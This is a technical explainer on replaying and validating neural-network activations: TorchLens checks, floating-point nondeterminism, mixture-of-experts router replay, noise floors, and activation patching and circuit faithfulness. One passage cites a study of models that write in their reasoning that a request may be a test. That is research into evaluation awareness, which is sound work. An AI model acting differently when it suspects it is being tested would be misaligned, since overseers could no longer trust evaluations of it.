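TorchLens best suits a researcher who is studying a small model and doesn't yet know what she is looking for. For one layer of a very large model, vLLM-Lens is the obvious choice, and she can still recompute some of the other values from the residual stream, as Transformer Debugger does.

### Checking the saved values

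A tool can save the wrong numbers without anybody noticing. For example, some PyTorch functions overwrite their input instead of creating a new tensor. If the tool has kept only a reference to the input, the record will contain the new values, which have the same shape as the original ones.

Suppose the record of the small network holds −7 where the true hidden sum was −1. The ReLU turns both into zero. If the researcher starts from the faulty hidden sums and replays the rest of the pass, she gets the correct output of 6, so comparing outputs can't reveal the error.

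TorchLens's validation procedure, as Taylor and Kriegeskorte describe it, compares every operation separately. It starts from the output, which the tool knows independently from running the model. It recomputes the output from the saved values of its parents and checks that the two match. Then it treats each parent in the same way, and continues backwards until it reaches values with no parents. For the faulty record, the procedure goes like this:

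| Value to check | Recomputed from its saved parent | Saved value | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Values after the ReLU | ReLU of (3, −7) = (3, 0) | (3, 0) | Yes |
| Hidden sums | (1 + 2, 1 − 2) = (3, −1) | (3, −7) | No |

Taylor and Kriegeskorte write that if an operation's saved value is right, a match establishes that its parents' values are right too. The middle row is a counterexample because the ReLU gives the same result for −7 as for −1. The procedure still works because the hidden sums get their own check in the next row.

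The tool cannot recompute values without parents, namely the model's input and any random numbers the model generates, because no earlier values produced them. Some errors in these values can therefore go unnoticed. For example, if a model generates noise and applies a ReLU to it, the saved noise could contain the wrong negative number in place of another and still pass every check, because ReLU turns both into zero.

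After recomputing a value from its saved parents, TorchLens replaces the parents with random numbers as a control, runs the function again, and requires a different result. For the output, the random numbers might be (0.5, 2), which give 2 × 0.5 + 5 × 2 = 11 instead of 6.

A faulty check could pass everything without the control. Suppose a bug made the tool return the saved output instead of recomputing it. The first comparison would always succeed, since it would compare 6 with itself. With random parents, the tool would still return 6, so the control would fail.

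Some correct operations give the same result for any input. Taylor and Kriegeskorte give the example of multiplying by zero, and TorchLens has extra rules to recognise such cases. A ReLU can cause a similar problem. If both hidden sums were negative, random negative numbers would also give (0, 0).

The PyPI page describes a weaker test, in which TorchLens reruns the model from each intermediate layer and checks whether the final output is correct. The record with −7 would pass this test. The paper's account is more detailed and describes the stronger test. To find out which test her version performs, a user could change a saved value by hand in a way that a ReLU hides and see if the check fails.

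Even the stronger test would not detect that someone had loaded the wrong version of the model, because it recomputes each value with the same functions and weights that produced it.

Taylor and Kriegeskorte ran the validation on all the image and video models in TorchVision, more than 700 models from the TIMM image library, the CORnet models of the visual system, all the models in TorchAudio, and two language models, BERT and GPT-2. The validation covers image models much more broadly than language models, and BERT and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards. At the time, Taylor and Kriegeskorte had not tested TorchLens with parallel computing, which large models need.

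### Memory and version limits

The full check needs every intermediate value in memory, which is no problem for small models. In the example on PyPI, AlexNet, an image model from 2012, produces 24 tensors for one picture, totaling 4.8 MB, compared with 248.7 MB for the model's weights.

Long prompts take up much more space. In the 32-layer model from the earlier examples, the attention weights for 1,000 tokens take about a gigabyte. Ordinary attention code also computes scores for later positions and then masks them out, which doubles the size. TorchLens would save the raw scores, the masked scores and the weights after the softmax separately, about 6 GB in total. At 10,000 tokens, the total would be over 600 GB. Saving only some of the operations would take less space but make the full check impossible.

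The PyPI page that describes the features above is for version 3.0.0, which the developer has withdrawn. The developer gave the reason as "Accidental major bump" and advised using 2.16.0 or 2.17.x instead, so the problem seems to have been the version number, not the code. The download-tracking site pepy.tech lists 2.17.0, from May 2026, as the latest version of *torchlens*, but it also counts downloads of a version 2.18.0. Anyone who publishes a replay should therefore report the exact version used.

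The most important restriction is that TorchLens can't log compiled models. PyTorch can compile a model with torch.compile, TorchScript or torch.export to make it run faster. A compiled model no longer calls the ordinary Python functions one by one, so TorchLens's wrappers have nothing to log. SourcePulse's *torchlens* summary, which covers a later state of the project, lists the same restriction. PyPI also warns of special behaviour with quantised models, which store numbers at low precision, and with one common method of splitting a model across GPUs. In these cases, TorchLens is supposed to raise an error or print a warning instead of saving wrong values.

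TorchLens can save a record to disk, but it can't validate the record after loading it. A researcher who receives a saved record from a colleague therefore has to repeat the pass with the model and the input, or trust that her colleague ran the check before saving. She also has to trust that the file is safe, because it can contain code that runs when she opens it.

### A correct record of the wrong run

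If someone gives the small network the input (2, 1) by mistake, the hidden sums are (3, 1) and the output is 11. Every operation in the record still passes validation, because the network computed these values correctly from the wrong input.

This mistake is easy to make with chat models. Before the model receives a conversation, a chat template joins the messages into one text, adding markers for the user's and the assistant's turns and often a system prompt and descriptions of available tools. If a researcher saves only the visible messages and later uses the wrong template, the model processes different tokens. The same happens if she leaves out the model's reasoning from an earlier turn when it was still part of the input.

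In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied models that sometimes write in their reasoning that a request may be a test. To find the neurons involved, they needed activations for the sentences where the models wrote this. They had generated the text with vLLM and chosen the sentences afterwards, so they had to feed the text back through the model to get the activations.

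For QwQ-32B, a model that carried out tasks over several turns, the researchers had saved the messages, the tool definitions, the model's reasoning and the number of input tokens the software reported for each turn. They applied the original chat template, restored earlier reasoning where the template had kept it, and added the reasoning from the current turn. When more than one reconstruction was possible, they chose the one whose token count matched the reported number. For example, if the software had reported 1,840 input tokens, and the reconstruction had 1,840 with the earlier reasoning and 1,215 without it, the original input must have included the earlier reasoning.

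For the OLMo 3 models, which answered single questions, they also required the count to match exactly. Before saving any activations, they also checked that the rebuilt text contained the suspicious sentences.

The token count is a good way to detect missing text or a wrong template, but different prompts can have the same count. For example, some chat templates insert the current date, and a different date may not change the count. The count also covers only the input. When software converts the model's written reasoning back into tokens, it may split a word differently than the model did. Saving the token IDs avoids both problems and takes very little space.

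Feng and colleagues also used two implementations of each model. They collected activations with nnsight and Hugging Face Transformers, then edited neurons in vLLM. Each model has 64 layers of 27,648 neurons, and the experiment depends on each neuron having the same number in both programs. They tested this, and also tested whether the edited model produced different tokens from the unedited one. The second test serves a similar purpose to TorchLens's random values, because an edit that has no effect may never have reached the model. They also turned off vLLM's usual optimisations so that their hooks would run on every pass.

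Layer numbers can cause the same kind of confusion. For one analysis, Feng and colleagues needed the residual stream entering layer 63, counting from zero. They had saved each layer's output, so the correct vector was the one saved for layer 62. Using the vector saved for layer 63 would not have produced an error, because both vectors have 5,120 numbers.

A reimplementation can give the right output for every input and still give the wrong result when an experiment changes a hidden value. Suppose a rewrite of the small network has hidden weights twice as large and output weights half as large. For the input (1, 2), the hidden sums become (6, −2), the values after the ReLU are (6, 0), and the output is still 1 × 6 + 2.5 × 0 = 6. The output also matches for every other input. But setting the second hidden unit to 1 after the ReLU now gives 8.5 instead of 11.

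Developers sometimes rescale a model like this on purpose, for example by merging the learned scale of a normalisation step into the next weight matrix, which can make the model easier to analyse. This does no harm as long as the researcher takes her recorded values and edits from the same version. If she wants to combine two versions, she should run both on the same token IDs and compare both their outputs and their activations at the point she plans to edit.

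## Why does a replay not return exactly the same numbers?

Even with the right weights, the right tokens and a sound record, a replay can differ from the original run in the last few digits. Computers round the result of every addition, so a sum depends on the order in which a program adds its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

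In the second line, the program has to store −99,999,999. 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the program rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

A forward pass involves many long sums. In a model of width 4,096, each entry of a query is the sum of 4,096 products. A replay uses the same formulas as the original run, but it may add the terms in a different order.

### What changes the order

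A GPU has many cores that work in parallel, and a small program called a kernel divides each operation among them. Suppose a kernel has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and keeps three significant digits. A single core adding from left to right gets 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 at every step. If two cores add two numbers each, they get 1,000 and 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

Kernels switch between such arrangements for speed, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the arrangement often depends on the batch size, which is how much input the model processes together. A large batch has enough separate sums to give every core its own. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several. The numbers a server computes for one user's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are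 using it.

The post demonstrates this with a matrix of 2,048 rows. It multiplies the first row by a second matrix, once alone and once as part of the whole matrix, and the two results for that row differ by up to 1,669. The inputs are artificial, with products as large as a million, so differences between real activations are far smaller.

A different type of GPU or a new software version can also change which kernel runs. When several GPUs share a layer, each adds up its own part of a sum before they combine the results, so moving from one GPU to four changes the order of the additions too.

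Processing a prompt all at once can give different numbers from processing it token by token. Attention adds up values from all earlier positions, often in blocks. Suppose each block holds 32 positions, and the model processes 48 new tokens with 80 already in the cache. A kernel that handles cached and new positions separately uses three blocks for the cached positions and two for the new ones. If the model processes all 128 tokens together, the kernel uses four blocks, so it groups the terms differently. This affects anyone who generates text and later feeds it back through the model to collect activations, as Feng and colleagues did.

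Researchers disagree about what causes the variation. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and rejects it for forward passes, which normally contain no operation whose order depends on which core finishes first. Its evidence is good, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues don't contradict this, because they changed the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size, all of which can change the order regardless of thread timing.

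A researcher who repeats a forward pass with the same machine, software and batch should therefore usually get identical numbers. If she doesn't, one of these conditions has probably changed, or there is a bug. Gradients are less reproducible. The backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, can add terms in an unpredictable order, so scores computed from gradients may vary even when the activations don't.

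### Forcing a fixed order

Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. The matrix multiplication kernel uses one arrangement for every input, which makes it about 20% slower. The attention kernel splits the cached positions into pieces, fixing the size of the pieces instead of their number. With 1,000 cached positions, an ordinary kernel might make four pieces of 250, while the new one makes three of 256 and one of 232, however many new tokens it is processing.

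To test the kernels, the lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token. With ordinary kernels, it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The remedy slows the server down. Generating 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The lab had done little to optimise the code, so these times are probably close to a worst case.

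SGLang adopted the approach the same month, when LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode built on the lab's work. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that such kernels need new implementations and slow down every request, including those that don't need reproducible results. They propose verified speculation instead, in which the server checks tokens after generating them.

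Deterministic execution still seems to be optional rather than standard in 2026. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training models with SGLang, treats small numerical differences between the generating and training software as something to work around. Fixed-order kernels guarantee identical results only for one model, one implementation and one type of device, so results can still differ between machines.

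### Rounding when saving

A tool may also round activations when it saves them. The size of the error depends on how many bits the format has for the mantissa, the part that stores a number's digits.

| Format | Bytes per number | Mantissa bits | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 4 | 23 | 0.000006% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 2 | 10 | 0.05% |
| bfloat16 | 2 | 7 | 0.4% |
| 8-bit (FP8, E4M3 version) | 1 | 3 | 6% |

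Saving an activation loses information when the tool uses a less precise format than the model did, for example if the model computes attention scores in 32 bits and the tool stores them in 16. Many models run in bfloat16, and saving their bfloat16 activations in that same format loses nothing.

Another 8-bit method stores each vector as whole numbers from −127 to 127 and one scale factor. One unusually large entry can therefore make many small ones round to zero. For example, if the largest entry is 127, the scale factor is 1, and an entry of 0.4 becomes zero.

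Quantised weights change the computation in every layer. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values before scaling. If a researcher records a model in bfloat16 and replays the upper layers with 4-bit weights, she is continuing the run with a slightly different model.

Rounding causes the largest relative errors in small activations. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) developed a way to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. They generated text with Llama 3.1 8B token by token, then processed the same text in one pass and compared the final activations. For the 2,048th generated token of each of 2,000 answers, they checked whether each number had the same exponent, which gives its rough size as a power of two, in both runs. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest entries in each vector, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096 entries. About 0.2% of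 all entries had exponents that differed by 100 or more. These extreme differences occur when numbers nearly cancel, leaving exactly zero in one run and a tiny remainder in the other. They produce huge percentage errors for individual entries but hardly change the vector.

### How far the outputs move

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Each model always output the most likely next token. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems across these set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32.

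AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was about 1 point in both 16-bit formats and 0.12 points in FP32. In bfloat16, the length of the model's answer to the same AIME problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

These results combine the original rounding differences with everything that follows once two runs choose different tokens. For a replay, keeping the text fixed is more useful. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) did this in *DiFR* by generating answers to 2,000 prompts in various set-ups and then processing each answer with vLLM on one H200 GPU. At each position, they checked whether this reference run would have chosen the same token. Both runs used the same random seed, so any disagreement came from the logits or the rules for choosing tokens.

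| Set-up that generated the text | Llama 3.1 8B, same token | Qwen3-30B-A3B, same token |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| A100 GPU instead of H200 | 99% | 97% |
| Four H200 GPUs instead of one | 99% | 98% |
| Hugging Face Transformers instead of vLLM | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit weights | 97% | 97% |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |

For Llama, changing the hardware or software made almost no difference, while quantisation was easy to detect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face changed more tokens than storing the key-value cache in 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues considered this difference too large to be harmless noise and left the Hugging Face runs out of their main analysis for that model.

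Comparing tokens is a crude way to check a replay, since most tokens are easy to predict. Even with the wrong random seed, 76% of Llama's tokens and 85% of Qwen's matched. Comparing activations is much more sensitive. Using compressed activations, Karvonen and colleagues could tell 4-bit weights from ordinary variation almost perfectly with two tokens, while comparing the chosen tokens required about 300 tokens.

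They also tested five companies that offer Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the companies whose answers diverged most from the reference were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A large difference in a replay often means the input was wrong, so it makes sense to check the token IDs before investigating the arithmetic.

### Small differences at discrete choices

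A small change usually remains fairly small as long as a model only adds, multiplies and applies smooth functions, but it can become large when the model has to choose between alternatives. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs on the same question. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers diverged from there.

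Small numerical differences can also change which features are active in a sparse autoencoder. Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Suppose one keeps two features, and the scores are 3.000, 1.502 and 1.498. If the second score falls by 0.003 and the third rises by 0.003, the third feature replaces the second. The reconstruction then loses a feature with a strength of about 1.5 and gains one of similar strength that may point in a completely different direction. This error is in addition to the autoencoder's normal approximation error.

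With a plain ReLU, a feature that crosses the threshold appears with a value close to zero, so the reconstruction barely changes. But a tool that lists active features will still show the new one. Researchers comparing these lists should check how strong the features are, not just whether they are active.

In the closest measurement, Ong and colleagues compared lists of the largest entries in two versions of the same activation vector. The lists mostly agreed, and the mismatches came from entries near the cutoff. The entries were ordinary activations rather than autoencoder features, so the mismatch rate for autoencoders could be quite different.

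In a mixture-of-experts model, the router makes a choice like this for every token in every layer that has experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the choice changes. The researchers had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then processed the same text in Megatron, a program for training models. About 10% of the routing decisions differed. Because each token passes through many layers, 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

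Some models also limit how many tokens an expert can take at a time. Other people's prompts can then affect which expert a token gets, even without rounding.

### Replaying the choice of experts

Ma and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another computes the probabilities of the same tokens to update the weights. The second program is essentially doing a replay in different software. If the two programs' probabilities differ too much, training can collapse.

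Rollout Routing Replay saves which experts the first program chose and makes the second program use them, but it doesn't save how much weight each expert gets. Suppose a router picks two of three experts, and the scores for A, B and C are 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00 in the first program and 2.00, 1.00 and 1.01 in the second. Without replay, the second program would use A and C. With replay, it uses A and B, and applies the softmax to its own scores for those two, 2.00 and 1.00. This gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269, slightly different from the 0.729 and 0.271 in the first program. Because the second program computes the weights from its own scores, it can still compute gradients for the router during training.

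Replay reduced the KL divergence between the two programs from 0.0015 to 0.00075 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-8B, which has no experts, had a divergence of 0.00064. So the choice of experts accounted for most of the extra divergence in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but ordinary rounding differences remained.

In one of these experiments, standard training collapsed after 60 steps, with a best average score of 62.2 on four mathematics tests. With replay, training ran for all 180 steps and reached 71.8, though it took about 3% longer. Ma and colleagues report the best score from a single run of each method, so the size of the gap could be partly luck. However, standard training also collapsed with another starting model, with DeepSeek-V2-Lite and on programming tasks.

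Other teams report mixed benefits from router replay. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change for stable reinforcement learning that is specific to mixture-of-experts models. In *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38%, but rewards rose similarly with and without it. *Miles v0.1* warns that replay may have little effect when generation and training run at the same time, because the two programs then differ for other reasons too.

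Interpretability researchers can use the same trick with little extra storage. If a model has 48 layers with experts and picks 8 of 128 experts in each layer for each token, the choices take 384 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes for one layer of the residual stream in the earlier examples. For an unedited replay, there is no reason not to reuse the recorded choices if the software allows it.

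With an edit, fixing the experts hides whatever part of the effect comes from sending tokens to other experts.

### Measuring the noise floor

Before interpreting an edit, a researcher needs to know how much her results vary without one. This variation is the noise floor. Suppose she wants to know whether an attention head helps the model prefer "Paris" to "Lyon". She can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the quantity to measure, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Lyon", and fix the token IDs.
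2. Run the unedited pass, say, 20 times under the conditions of the experiment. The hook should be attached but return the activation unchanged. If the edited runs will start from saved activations, these runs should too, and if the batch size will vary, it should vary here as well.
3. Record the lowest and highest results, for example 4.97 and 5.04.
4. Run the edited pass in the same way, and count an effect only if the results fall outside that range. A result of 5.01 is no evidence of an effect, while 4.2 clearly is.

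If the experiment averages over many prompts, the researcher should calculate the average separately for each repetition and compare those averages. Noise in single prompts partly cancels out, so an average can reveal smaller effects than a single prompt can.

It also helps to check the number format of the logits. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so an effect of 0.02 may not show up at all, or may look like 0.125.

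The 20 unedited runs may well be identical if nothing varies between them. Their range is then zero, so any edit that changes the result would seem to count, even though an edit with no real effect can change how later sums round. A useful control adds random changes about as large as the format's rounding error at the same point in the network and uses the resulting spread as the noise floor. For checking companies, Karvonen and colleagues similarly suggest running the reference with a small deliberate change, such as an 8-bit key-value cache, and treating differences no larger than those it causes as harmless.

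Making the noise floor too wide is also a mistake. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B from different GPUs, their main test could no longer detect an increase in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. With matching hardware and software, the test could detect the increase within a few thousand tokens. If the whole experiment runs on one type of GPU, the unedited passes should run only on that type.

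For a mixture-of-experts model, the researcher should run the edit both with the experts fixed to the recorded ones and with the router selecting them again, and measure a separate noise floor for each. If the effect appears only when the router selects the experts, the edit probably works by changing which experts the model uses.

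## How does changing a recorded activation test an explanation?

People who explain a model's behaviour usually claim that a particular component carries some piece of information, and replaying the computation with that component's activation changed can test the claim. For example, the language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) claimed that a few attention heads copy this name to the end of the sentence. If so, replacing those heads' activations with ones recorded from a sentence about other people should make "Mary" less likely. If the output stays the same, either the claim is wrong or another part of the network makes up for the change.

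### Activation patching

The standard version of this test is activation patching:

1. Choose an original prompt and an altered one with the same number of tokens, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is".
2. Choose what to measure, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
3. Run both prompts and record the activations of the original run.
4. Repeat the altered run, replacing one activation with the recorded one.
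5. Calculate how much of the original result comes back.

If D is the logit difference, the restored share is

(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered)

Suppose D is 4 on the original prompt, −2 on the altered one, and 2.5 after patching. The patch restored (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 75% of the effect. A patch that doesn't change D scores 0%, and scores can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%.

A high score is weak evidence for an explanation if the patch is large. For example, replacing the residual stream after layer 10 at every position always gives a score of 100%, because the later layers have no other source of information about the prompt.

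The result of a patch can also depend on its direction. In the earlier program, A = X, B = X, and Y = A or B, with X = 1 as the original input and X = 0 as the altered one. Restoring A in the altered run changes Y from 0 to 1, which is 100% of the effect. But putting the altered A into the original run doesn't change Y, because B is still 1. If the program computed "A and B" instead, restoring A would have no effect, and putting the altered A into the original run would change Y from 1 to 0. Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient, given everything else in the altered run, while damaging it tests whether the model can produce the original output without it.

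Researchers can also use patching to compare explanations. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models that track the order of objects through a series of rearrangements. A model could apply one rearrangement per layer, or combine neighbouring rearrangements into groups of two, then four, then eight. The researchers altered the first rearrangement, then restored the activations from the beginning of the sequence up to a chosen position. With eight rearrangements, if the model works step by step, restoring the first four positions after layer 3 should be enough to recover the original answer. If it combines groups, all eight positions must be restored, because the information has already moved further along the sequence. The models consistently combined groups, some using a shortcut, and the researchers found no evidence of step-by-step tracking.

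### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

A researcher who wants to remove a component's contribution has to replace it with some other value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on half of the prompts and 12 on the other half, and a later layer subtracts 11 and uses the result, which is normally −1 or 1.

Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, so the later layer gets −11, far outside its usual range. If the output changes, the cause may be this unusual value rather than the loss of information. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its mean, 11, which removes only the difference between the prompts. Resampling uses the neuron's value on another prompt, so the later layer always gets a normal value, though that value may happen to match the original.

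Mean ablation and resampling therefore leave intact whatever is the same on every prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows why this matters, using a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses the input only for the tokens' positions. These are the same for every input, so resampling the connection from the input to this head has no effect, while zero-ablating it breaks the model.

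Earlier researchers used zero ablation to decide which connections were part of the correct answer, then tested three automatic search methods that rely on resampling. None recovered the full answer. When Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the correct answer too, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

### Path patching and causal scrubbing

Replacing an attention head's output affects everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the change to chosen routes. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, the researcher replaces its output but holds all other attention heads at their recorded values, so the change can reach the logits only through the residual connections and the MLPs. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference directly and another 1.5 by influencing a later head. Ordinary patching would remove all 3.5, while path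 patching would remove only the direct 2.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* extends resampling to test a whole explanation at once. Any explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a head only signals the position of a repeated name, its outputs on any two sentences that repeat a name at the same position should be interchangeable, even if the names differ. The researcher replaces every activation with one from a random input that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the model still performs as well.

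This test refutes the claim that Y depends only on B in the program above. If the claim were true, replacing A with its value from a run on any other input would not change the output. But when X is 0 and the replacement comes from a run with X = 1, the output is 1 instead of 0. If both inputs are equally common, this happens in a quarter of the runs.

An explanation that treats no two inputs as equivalent always passes, because it permits no swaps. Passing is therefore strong evidence for an explanation only if it permits many swaps. Causal scrubbing can also take a lot of compute, because it treats every path through the network separately and, as Miller and colleagues note, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

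| Test | Result | Claim that this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Output stays the same | The task needs this component |
| Mean ablation or resampling | Output changes | Differences in this activation between prompts don't matter for the task |
| Path patching | Output stays the same | The component affects the output along this path |
| Causal scrubbing | Performance drops | The model uses only the information that the explanation names |

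### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They built sentences like the one about Mary and John from 15 templates. On 100,000 of these, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. For the altered sentences, they used three unrelated names so that none was the obvious answer.

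Replacing the direct contribution of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, counting from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads put 59% of their attention on the right name on average. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

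The next step was to find out what makes these heads attend to the right name. Path patching into their queries identified four earlier heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and, further back, heads that detect the repetition. The proposed explanation is that 26 heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. A subnetwork thought to perform a task is called a circuit.

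When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the heads outside their 26-head circuit, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They also report that it failed their most difficult tests. They left the MLPs intact throughout, but removing all MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of its sentences right and studies the failures. (The 99.3% above only required the right name to beat the wrong one.)

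### How much the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit with different methods. They list six choices researchers must make, including what value to use as a replacement and whether to remove whole components or only the connections between them. They also found that no two of seven earlier studies had made the same choices.

Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Removing connections instead of components gave much higher scores. The version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues had proposed, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. In other versions, some scores fell below zero.

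The result also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 2 and the model's is 2.25, which gives 89%. If we calculate the percentages first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Calculating the percentage for each prompt separately gave some percentages in the tens of thousands and showed that the circuit did not behave like the model on many prompts. The 87% is partly the result of scores that are too high cancelling out scores that are too low.

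Some of this variation is reasonable. Miller and colleagues argue that zero ablation is right for a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation is right for one who only wants to know how the model selects between names. But the score also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean, which doesn't change what the researcher is asking. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a full description of the method.

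Published circuits can also be larger than necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests six circuits and reports that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well those two approximated the model.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used a shared benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to try to make such results comparable. It specifies the altered version of every prompt, has a private test set, and subtracts a baseline, the logit difference when everything is ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit 3, and the baseline 1, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 67%. Without the baseline, it would be 75%.

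The benchmark tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and calculates two overall scores. The first measures how well the circuits perform the task, and the second measures how much their performance differs from the full model's. The scores diverge because GPT-2 small has two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that make the right name less likely. A circuit without them might reach 120% of the full model's performance, which raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.2 in the second. The second score is therefore better for finding out what the model does.

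The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's effect from gradients or trained a mask that switches components on and off. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects improved results further. The benchmark also tests how well methods locate a specific variable inside an activation. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples which directions to swap, did best on this test, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

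A benchmark makes methods comparable by fixing the choices, but those choices may still be wrong. GPT-2 small, the model with the famous circuit, scored 10% or less on all the other tasks, and Mueller and colleagues caution that it may use different mechanisms from larger models.

### Activations the model never produces

Critics of patching object that it can put a model into a state that never occurs naturally, so we may learn nothing from the result about how the model normally works. Zero ablation and random noise are the most likely to do this. Mean ablation can do it too. For example, if a neuron is always either 0 or 10, replacing its activation with a mean of 5 gives it a value it never normally takes.

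Mueller and colleagues prefer activations from real prompts because each component then takes only values it can actually have. However, the combination of values may still be new. For example, a patched run might contain one head's output from a sentence about Mary and everything else from a sentence about Anna.

In the program where Y = A or B, only unnatural combinations show that the program uses both values, so a test shouldn't require every combination to be natural. A better precaution is to try several replacement values and trust the effects that appear with all of them.

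### Compensation by later layers

Wang and colleagues found "backup heads" that copy the right name only when the usual heads are missing. Someone who ablates the usual heads will therefore underestimate how much they normally contribute.

Normalisation can also compensate for damage. If removing a head's output reduces the divisor from 5 to 4, every other contribution to the residual stream is 25% larger after division. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) cites earlier work that found compensation in several model families and attributed part of it to normalisation.

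Path patching helps here because it holds later heads at their recorded values, so they can't respond to the change. Suppose changing one head's output lowers the logit difference by 2 when the later heads are held fixed, but by only 0.7 when they can respond. The head's direct contribution is 2, and 0.7 is its net effect after the later heads make up for the other 1.3.

Garg and Beck studied how models recover from damaged prompts, such as prompts with some words replaced. They ran the model on a damaged prompt, restored activations from the clean one, and measured the change in the logit of the correct answer. In a 10-layer model that they had trained on number sequences, restoring a damaged position in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring damaged positions had almost no effect, and restoring undamaged ones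 had more. Near the last layer, nearly all of the effect came from restoring the final position. Pretrained language models with up to 32 billion parameters showed the same general pattern.

A researcher who patches only the activation at the damaged word in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the word doesn't matter, because its influence has already moved to other positions in the text.

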